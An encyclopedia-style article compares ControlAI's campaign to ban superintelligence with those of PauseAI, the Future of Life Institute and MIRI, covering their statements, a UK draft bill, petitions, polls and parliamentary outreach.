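# ControlAI's relations with PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, allied campaigns and the frontier AI companies

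## ControlAI, its allies and what each of them demands

ControlAI is a London non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It cites extinction risk, the possibility that AI beyond human control kills all or nearly all people. PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) share that fear, but the four groups make different demands, and the differences affect whether a company could lawfully train its next model.

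Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and runs it as chief executive. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded the open-source research collective EleutherAI. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain, which means it has no shareholders, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity.

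Leahy has since begun speaking for ControlAI, as has Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's co-founder and chief technology officer. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the two set out ControlAI's policy and write as "we" throughout. Both also appeared before a committee of the House of Commons of Canada, where Leahy asked for an international agreement and for Canada to prevent superintelligence on its own soil. According to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries where it works, which are Canada, Britain, Germany and the United States. Fortune (2026) also reported activity in the three countries outside Britain.

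Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023. It is a network of local volunteer groups and is best known for small protests outside AI companies' offices. In September 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and a new grant from FLI. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is a separate organisation.

FLI is an American non-profit. PauseAI took its central idea from FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for laboratories to pause the training of their largest models. FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign, and ControlAI displays the endorsement on its home page.

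MIRI, a research non-profit, is by far the oldest of the four. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that it dates from 2000. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from that argument and proposes a treaty, arguing that governments need a response even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. Its references on expert opinion include a collection of quotations compiled by ControlAI, but this citation is not evidence that the two organisations worked together.

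### The wording of the demands

ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out their demands in five texts. Three come from ControlAI: separate *Campaign Statements* for British and German lawmakers, and a draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The other two are PauseAI's public statement and FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

| Text | What it would prohibit | Who must act | What would end the prohibition |
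|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, UK statement | Nothing; it is a request for regulation | The UK | There is none to end |
| ControlAI, German statement | Developing superintelligence | A national government, by negotiating an international regime | No condition |
| ControlAI, draft bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | AI developers and the Home Secretary | No condition, so only repeal |
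| PauseAI, public statement | Training the most powerful general AI systems | The governments of the world, by treaty | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |

The British campaign statement is the mildest of the five. As of May 2026, ControlAI describes superintelligent systems in it as a danger to national and global security and asks the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Compulsory testing would count as binding regulation, and so would a licensing scheme that let companies keep building stronger models. Lawmakers who support the statement accept that superintelligence is dangerous and that companies need enforceable rules,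 but their support is not an endorsement of a ban.

ControlAI's home page presents prohibition as the way to prevent extinction and, a little further down, counts more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters of its "superintelligence campaign". A reader could easily miss that the statement these lawmakers support still seems to call for binding regulation, not prohibition. In July 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took the bill to Parliament, wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his fellow supporters backed ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". He presented his own plan for a prohibition separately. Sobel had already gone beyond the statement in December 2025, when he argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal.

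There is better evidence of parliamentary support for an actual ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported a letter of 11 September 2026 in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler signed the letter and are also listed as supporters of the campaign statement. These four have explicitly asked for a ban, which cannot be said of people who supported only the statement.

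In the April 2026 English version of its German statement, ControlAI calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. As Leahy and Alfour explain the phrase, countries would inspect one another's compliance, and a country that broke the agreement would face escalating consequences such as export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. The German page says "Canada should negotiate" instead of "Germany should negotiate". The AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records the same demand in the Canadian campaign, so someone probably adapted the Canadian text and forgot to change the country. With that correction, the statement commits supporters to backing a negotiation but does not address domestic law.

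PauseAI's demand covers more AI systems and includes a condition for ending the pause. It wants governments to sign a treaty "implementing a pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", wording that does not mention superintelligence. PauseAI called the pause "temporary" until September 2025. It dropped the word because some readers had reasonably taken it as a prediction that safe methods would arrive soon, but said its position had not changed. The pause would last until the condition is met, which could take decades or might never happen.

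The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement demands a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Strictly read, this makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after scientists and the public had been persuaded. The institute's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition.

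ControlAI defines superintelligence in several ways, more by its power than by its cognition. Its home page refers to AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, on a proposal by Sobel for emergency shutdown powers, describes systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A model that outperformed every human at science but had no means of acting in the world, and so threatened no government, would be superintelligent by FLI's definition but perhaps not by ControlAI's.

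### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step toward an international agreement. Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, brought it to the Commons on 8 September 2026. The UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) page for that day lists "Artificial superintelligence" as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November.

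The bill's prospects were poor from the start. On the day it was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not think the bill the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, pointed out that private members' bills very rarely become law.

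Still, the draft is the only one of the five texts with operative provisions, and it shows how ControlAI would put a ban into law. It defines a superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quoted a nearly identical definition from the bill as introduced.

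Much of the draft concerns what ControlAI calls precursors, the things a developer would need or achieve on the way. Computing power is a precursor resource. The Home Secretary would monitor it, and large providers would have to keep a register of who uses how much and for what. Precursor skills are abilities of the AI system, initially carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvement in any of these skills. Automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI development without a person approving each main stage, is a precursor "accelerant", and doing it intentionally would be a crime.

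The central offence is to develop superintelligence, or facilitate its development, on purpose or with reckless disregard for the risk. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the models and hardware involved. The same penalties apply to automating AI research. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary code are no defence.

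The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. Emergency orders to a developer would lapse after six months unless renewed. The ban itself has no expiry date, no review clause and no test that a safe system could pass to gain an exemption.

### Three test cases

The proposals differ on whether a company could train a model stronger than any today but short of superintelligence. PauseAI's treaty would forbid it, since such a model would plainly be among the most powerful general systems, but the treaty's drafters would have to set the exact threshold because PauseAI's sentence has none. The British campaign statement would allow it, subject to rules that nobody has yet specified. The German statement and FLI's appear to allow it too, but neither defines when the development of superintelligence begins.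 If a company has declared superintelligence to be its goal, every large training run is arguably part of the development these two statements would prohibit.

The bill is stricter here than ControlAI's usual slogan suggests. Work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. A company that set out to make its model better at independent hacking would therefore commit the main offence, even if the model was far from able to overpower the state. If the improvement was a side effect of general training, the court would presume a substantial risk and ask whether a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. Any company that let its models run much of its research would commit a crime, however strong or weak the resulting model was. Much would depend on the regulations, which ControlAI's draft requires to be proportionate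 to the risk. Even so, for a general-purpose model that improves at everything at once, the bill could come close to a British version of PauseAI's pause.

If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but the public objected, FLI's prohibition would stay in place, because its statement makes public buy-in a separate condition. The statement includes no way to measure buy-in, though, and a poll, a referendum and a parliamentary vote could give different results. PauseAI's condition is harder to apply to this case. Its "democratic control" is control over the systems once they exist, which a public can have without having agreed to their construction. One could argue that control is not democratic if it cannot stop a project, but the wording does not settle this. It also leaves unclear who has to "know" that the systems are safe.

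Under the bill, only Parliament could lift the prohibition, by repealing the law, whatever scientists or the public thought. The rest of the draft leaves a developer little room to argue that a truly safe system cannot damage the country's security and so falls outside the definition. For example, a court judging recklessness would consider extra precautions that served to prevent superintelligence but disregard those that served to manage its risks once built. Neither of ControlAI's campaign statements sets a condition for lifting a prohibition, and one of them contains no prohibition at all.

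The third case is a country that legislates alone. PauseAI demands a treaty, and its wording leaves open whether it would welcome a single national pause as a start. FLI names no actor, so a national law would fit its wording but fall far short of its purpose. The bill would be a national law of this kind. It would not cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, but work would count as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organisational steps happened there. A laboratory might still break the law if it designed a model in London and trained it in Texas, but not if it moved the entire project to Texas. Sobel concedes that his bill may not bring about an international agreement by itself, but he hopes it will force the government to face the problem.

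Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's case for a country renouncing superintelligence before others do while opposing an American ban on new data centres. They argue that the country would give up nothing useful, because nobody could control a superintelligence and it would threaten its host as much as anyone else. But they say that its precursors, such as computing power and today's models, have military, scientific and economic value, so a country that restricted them on its own would disarm while its rivals carried on. They therefore want such restrictions only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

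The bill is hard to reconcile with that position. It provides for monitoring of computing power and sets no general cap, much as Leahy and Alfour would wish. But its limits on precursor skills and its criminal ban on automating AI research would bind developers in Britain from the outset, whether or not other countries joined. Leahy and Alfour were writing about the United States, which has far more AI industry to lose, and perhaps ControlAI thinks the loss to Britain would be acceptable. Their warning that companies would respond to a data-centre ban by moving the work abroad still applies to the British bill.

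## The Future of Life Institute and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence

FLI wrote the Statement on Superintelligence, circulated it and released it on 22 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories that day. FLI's website now shows two misleading dates for the launch: 22 September 2025 in its list of open letters, and 27 March 2026 on the original press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. FLI's newsletter from the end of October 2025, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirms the October date.

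The Statement on Superintelligence has the support of both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of today's AI, also signed it. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Prince Harry and Meghan; the singer Kate Bush; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. FLI counted five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence letter on extinction risk in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's newsletter also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without giving names or numbers, although several of the frontier labs are openly trying to build the superintelligence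 that the statement asks governments to prohibit.

The Statement on Superintelligence passed 15,000 signatures on the first day and had almost 65,000 by the end of October. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported 134,015, about four times as many as its 2023 pause letter has. About 5,000 came through a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group. FLI confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the signatures it publishes. It marks a signature as "verified" only after further steps, such as contacting the signer directly. The total is decent evidence that many people oppose superintelligence, though signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to further action.

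FLI released a US poll with the statement. Hardin reported that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since people can dislike the status quo without opposing a race, and the 95% presumably includes people with no opinion.

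In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed with a prohibition lasting until the statement's two conditions are met, and 9% disagreed. Agreement was five points higher than in the first poll, but that poll covered all adults and used different wording, so the rise may not be a trend. Both polls were about a prohibition that could end, so neither measures support for the unconditional prohibition in ControlAI's draft bill.

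### ControlAI's part in the statement

ControlAI appears to have had no part in making the statement. Fortune credited FLI alone with writing and circulating it, and Hardin's release mentions no partner organisation. FLI does acknowledge another group's contribution, Ekō's 5,000 signatures, on the statement's website.

ControlAI's own account also suggests that it did not help gather signatures for the statement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrea Miotti (2026) summarised the organisation's results from December 2024 to January 2026, a period that includes the statement's launch. He claimed credit for parliamentary debates, hearings in Canada, 18 media publications and 14 videos with online creators, but did not mention the statement. A summary this detailed would probably have included a petition of this size if ControlAI had helped gather the names. This evidence is indirect and does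 not rule out informal promotion by ControlAI's staff.

It is also unclear whether Miotti signed. FLI's release and newsletter don't name him, but they mention only a few dozen signatories, most of them far more famous than he is. PauseAI's support is easier to establish, because its home page, *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future*, displays the statement's full sentence and its signature count.

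### Endorsements, hearings and a second declaration

The clearest tie between the two organisations is Anthony Aguirre's endorsement of ControlAI's campaign, which he wrote in FLI's terms. He says on the ControlAI home page that if people are going to build superintelligence, "we'd need to ensure that it is safe". Someone could hold that view and still think ControlAI's unconditional bill goes too far.

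Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed FLI's statement and has also endorsed ControlAI, praising its "vital work informing policymakers" and calling for an international agreement that covers the risks of superintelligence. She was linked to FLI before the statement as a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that published an open letter with FLI in February 2024. Her support for both organisations is good evidence that they appeal to the same people, but it does not show that they work together.

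Miotti lists himself and a ControlAI colleague among the witnesses at a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, along with Tegmark and Aguirre from FLI, Connor Leahy, Malo Bourgon from MIRI, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who heads the campaign group Evitable. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that its work "led to" these hearings. This is plausible, as ControlAI had been briefing Canadian parliamentarians, though with only one staff member in the country. But the claim is ControlAI's own, and parliamentary committees choose their own subjects and witnesses. Miotti does not claim to have brought in FLI or MIRI. The hearings may be a sign that Canadian parliamentarians regard the three organisations as voices on the same problem.

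The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 4 March 2026 is a more formal tie, because the organisations endorsed it in their own names. It has 33 principles, including mandatory labels for AI chatbots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Hardin (2026) reported in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners wrote it in workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. FLI seems to have done much of the organising, since it lists the declaration among its projects, issued the press release and published the accompanying poll.

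*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists ControlAI, PauseAI and FLI among its supporting organisations. Miotti, Aguirre, Tegmark and Bourgon also endorsed it as individuals. Neither FLI's release nor the declaration's site makes clear whether ControlAI attended the workshops or only endorsed the finished text. Endorsement alone would mean little, since the list includes hundreds of organisations, among them a river club and a travel website.

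One principle in the declaration ControlAI endorsed is that governments should prohibit superintelligence "until" FLI's two conditions hold. Ekō reproduces this principle in its petition *Say No To Reckless AI*. The wording is slightly weaker than the original statement's "not lifted before", because it suggests that the prohibition should end once the conditions hold. ControlAI has therefore endorsed a conditional prohibition in the declaration and drafted an unconditional one for the British Parliament. It may see no conflict if it expects the conditions to remain unmet for decades. Another principle in the declaration, against AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, is much closer to the bill's ban on automated AI research.

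MIRI's ties to ControlAI are similar. Bourgon testified in Canada and endorsed the declaration. In September 2025 PauseAI announced that PauseAI UK and ControlAI would host a London launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI called the party "unofficial", so it is evidence that PauseAI UK and ControlAI cooperated to support the book, not that either ran a joint project with MIRI.

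### Money

PauseAI announced FLI's grant in the same newsletter, where it called the grant a "significant boost" and advertised four paid positions but did not give the sum. A grant is a stronger tie than an endorsement because the recipient may come to depend on it, though nothing in the announcement suggests that FLI attached conditions or gained a say in PauseAI's campaigns.

There seems to be no comparable announcement of an FLI grant to ControlAI. Aguirre's endorsement is not evidence of a grant, since people often endorse campaigns they do not fund. ControlAI's other income is also hard to trace. Miotti's summary of the year names no donors. It describes a team of fewer than 15 people with a budget that is small "compared to the scale of the problem", and ends by asking donors and partners to get in touch.

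FLI is the larger organisation, with more than 35 full-time staff. In early 2026 it began an advertising campaign in five American states with a budget of up to $8 million.

### Famous names and named lawmakers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI have similar ideas about how opposition becomes effective. FLI introduces its statement as a way to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. When an opinion is common knowledge, people know that others share it, and so become more willing to act on it. ControlAI's home page uses the same phrase and describes common knowledge of the threat as essential to preventing it.

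The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI differ in whom they recruit. FLI has gathered signatures on many subjects for over a decade. *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 names on a letter about research priorities, 34,378 on one about autonomous weapons, and 3,789 on one from scientists supporting a United Nations ban on nuclear weapons. FLI also funds doctoral fellowships, grades AI companies on safety, and is working with Florida's governor on training for crisis counsellors who deal with harm from AI companions. ControlAI concentrates on the extinction risk from superintelligence and mainly seeks commitments from individual lawmakers. By its own count, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign.

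A lawmaker's signature matters more than that of a celebrity such as Kate Bush, because a lawmaker can table amendments and be voted out for abandoning the commitment. ControlAI has therefore gained more powerful supporters in Britain, but for a weaker demand, since its British campaign statement lacks the prohibition that FLI's signatories have asked for. FLI's signatories do include one sitting member of the US Congress, Don Beyer.

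### Agreement on a single sentence

Such a broad coalition may agree on very little. FLI's introduction lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction as concerns, and the signatories' comments in Hardin's launch release diverge further. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls smarter-than-human machines immoral, and Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Bengio, however, writes about what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which seems to imply that they should eventually build it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, regards the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His interpretation is awkward for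 ControlAI, which wants superintelligence banned.

Most of these differences would matter only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Until then, all the signatories can sincerely ask governments to stop companies from building it. If scientists did agree, Russell and Bengio would presumably accept superintelligence, while Fry and Moore might not. Anyone who signed because they feared unemployment would have to rely on the statement's condition of public buy-in, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still take their job.

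Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected on more practical grounds. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign". He thought enforcing a prohibition everywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He also could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

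The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The writer Scott Alexander argued that it can be useful for people to declare a shared aim before they work out specific plans. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that the word "until" had provoked Ball, because he saw it as a concession to people like Ball. Soares would have written a different text but signed anyway, to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

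Mowshowitz also signed, although he had refused to sign FLI's 2023 pause letter. He thinks that letter did lasting harm, because opponents have used it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. The Decoder still associated FLI with the letter when it reported on the new statement's launch, under the headline *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Mowshowitz thinks the new statement would barely affect AI development for some years if its critics are right that superintelligence is far off.

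The replies persuasively defend what FLI set out to do, which was to show that people who agree on almost nothing else oppose a race to superintelligence. Their varied reasons make that agreement more striking. But Ball was right that the difficult choices come later, and a signature is poor evidence of how someone would make them. MIRI's proposed treaty and ControlAI's bill both spell out such a prohibition in detail, and Russell's signature on FLI's statement is no reason to think he would support either.

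## PauseAI and British campaign groups: briefing lawmakers and organising the public

ControlAI's staff spend much of their time explaining the danger of superintelligence to politicians, usually one at a time. PauseAI recruits volunteers to write to their representatives, run local groups and march. Each organisation also does some of the other's work, and in Britain both have tried to amend the same bill.

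### The Direct Institutional Plan in Westminster

ControlAI published its method, the Direct Institutional Plan, in March 2025. Under the plan, ControlAI drafts policies against superintelligence, informs everyone with a role in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. The plan invites any citizen or organisation to do the same independently, so a group that follows it may have no other tie to ControlAI.

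ControlAI's plan in Britain has five steps. Its staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask each one to support the campaign statement, which calls for binding regulation but not a ban. They then encourage those who support it to speak publicly and, finally, to act in Parliament by securing a debate or tabling an amendment. Several MPs and their staff warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

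The most detailed figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had the support of 125 lawmakers, with 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, so ControlAI can't expect to win over half of the remaining MPs.

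ControlAI's home page still gave the British total as "over 125" in August 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have gained more than 20 supporters by then. Recruitment may have slowed, or ControlAI may not have updated the round number. Its work is at an earlier stage in Canada, where it counts more than 30 lawmakers as supporters, and in the United States, where the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in about nine months.

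Some British parliamentarians have acted with ControlAI's help. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax thanked it for helping him prepare his speech, which Westminster Brief reproduces in *AI systems risks*. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and also thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Liz Lloyd, dismissed the idea. Hersey (2026) reported that she argued Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI.

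In March 2026 Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's input. The amendment concerns emergency shutdown powers covering data centres and AI systems, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. Sobel's own bill followed in September, along with a letter asking the prime minister to back it. ControlAI published the letter, and according to Stan, 15 former ministers signed it.

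ControlAI is not behind everything Parliament does on advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open the debate in the Commons chamber on 19 November, and mentioned no role for ControlAI. Lake has a clearer link to PauseAI UK, which believes he used its notes for a speech in December 2025.

The campaign's supporters do not always share ControlAI's aims. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, described Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI. For Berger, success would mean both formal recognition of the threat from AI and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities".

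### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns to judge whether recruiting 125 supporters in 16 months is impressive. They chose campaigns that varied in method, scale and political context, and recorded how many people each one recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had and how much it asked of its supporters. ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at a rate of about 94 a year. The table shows the six other campaigns that recruited parliamentarians, with rates calculated from the totals.

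| Campaign | Supporters | What they did | Period | Rate per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| ControlAI | 125 | Signed the campaign statement | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | Backed a referendum on the EU | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
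| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | Signed open letters against net zero policies | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informally |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | Joined a network | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | 375 | Joined all-party groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

The remaining two campaigns collected pledges from local councillors and from voters.

lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI is at or near the top for speed, with "fewer resources and fewer advantages than any comparable campaign". The claim about resources conflicts with their own figures. The People's Pledge had four to six staff in all, against ControlAI's nine to 15, and Zero Hour had fewer people working on Parliament. They are on firmer ground about advantages. Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and polls already showed 61% of the public in favour of a referendum.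 When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

The figure of 94 also depends on which lawmakers one counts. Without the devolved legislatures it falls to about 70, and for MPs alone it is roughly 35, well below the figure for the People's Pledge. The assessment counts from December 2024, but ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November and has elsewhere given September, which would lower the overall rate to about 75. The assessment also rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, on a par with Zero Hour's request to back a specific bill. This seems generous for a statement that asks the government to keep its own promise.

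Both authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft, which ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. The authors disclose these ties and invite criticism. Their arithmetic is easy to check, but the ties are a reason to discount their verdict on cost-effectiveness, especially because speed of recruitment is a poor measure of influence. The Climate Change Act followed the Big Ask campaign, while ControlAI has not yet changed a law.

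ControlAI also has little access to ministers. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is lopsided because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and peers. However, ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

### Whether a convinced politician will act

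PauseAI's leaders think briefings have a more basic weakness, because a lawmaker who is convinced may still not act without public pressure. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, imagine a ControlAI expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The MEP believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever written to her about superintelligence. If they had been writing for six months, the same briefing might have moved her to act. Da Rui and Fournes also cite a real MEP, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

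They also make an argument about reputation, drawn from Fournes's years in finance. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone is ruined. Politicians who warn about AI early face a similar risk if they turn out to be wrong, so even those who are privately worried keep quiet. With a visible movement behind them, they would not be speaking alone. The movement's letters needn't be eloquent, because in this view politicians pay more attention to how many people write and how much the writers seem to care.

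Da Rui and Fournes classify campaign groups using roles defined by the movement strategist Bill Moyer. They class ControlAI and MIRI as "Reformers", who work inside institutions, and PauseAI as a "Change Agent", which organises citizens into a group that politicians can see and count. Moyer's other roles are the "Citizen", which covers the concerned public and the experts and communicators who inform it, and the "Rebel", who uses defiance to force an issue onto the agenda. PauseAI also protests, but it says it does so to show how large and serious its support is. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the scheme is a rule of thumb, and they present it in an appeal for donations. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of money in October 2026.

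Events in Britain only partly support Da Rui and Fournes's argument. ControlAI's supporters have tabled an amendment, introduced a bill and spoken in debates without a mass movement behind them. About half of its supporters in Westminster are peers, who never face an election, so a lack of concerned voters can't be holding them back. But these steps are fairly easy for a backbencher or a peer. The government would have to take on the industry, and it has refused. Da Rui and Fournes's argument fits that refusal much better. They also concede that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without much of a public movement, but think the commercial pressure to build AI is too strong for that to happen again.

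Evidence on what letters achieve is limited. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led directly to only five to ten signatures. On its home page, ControlAI attributes its support partly to "thousands of messages from people like you". If the estimate of five to ten is right, a meeting is a far better way to win a signature. Letters could still matter later, when a supporter has to decide whether to take a political risk, but nobody seems to have measured this.

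ControlAI does not seem to have answered da Rui and Fournes directly, but an adviser who had given more than 140 briefings had already explained its approach earlier in 2026. ControlAI expects common knowledge of the threat to build slowly at first and then, past some point, to spread through politicians' own networks. This is close to Fournes's point about safety in numbers, except that ControlAI expects the numbers to come largely from politicians' colleagues.

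The adviser also described a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, since knowing about the danger was not enough. ControlAI now suggests specific actions earlier in the conversation. Some politicians who are already convinced may do nothing simply because nobody has given them a manageable task, which is much easier to fix than a shortage of concerned voters.

### Shared events, shared tools and separate campaigns

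In practice, ControlAI and PauseAI both brief lawmakers and organise the public. ControlAI has a tool for writing to MPs and runs Citizens Chapters, local groups where people concerned about superintelligence can meet and campaign. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI UK proposed and helped organise a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. It also wrote an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled it. Sobel's shutdown amendment was to the same bill, but there is no sign that the two groups coordinated their proposals.

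Their clearest joint activity was the London launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares's book on 22 September 2025, though holding a party together requires little agreement on policy. Connor Leahy's talk at PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference in London that June, is weaker evidence of cooperation, because PauseAI lists him among the speakers but mentions no role for ControlAI.

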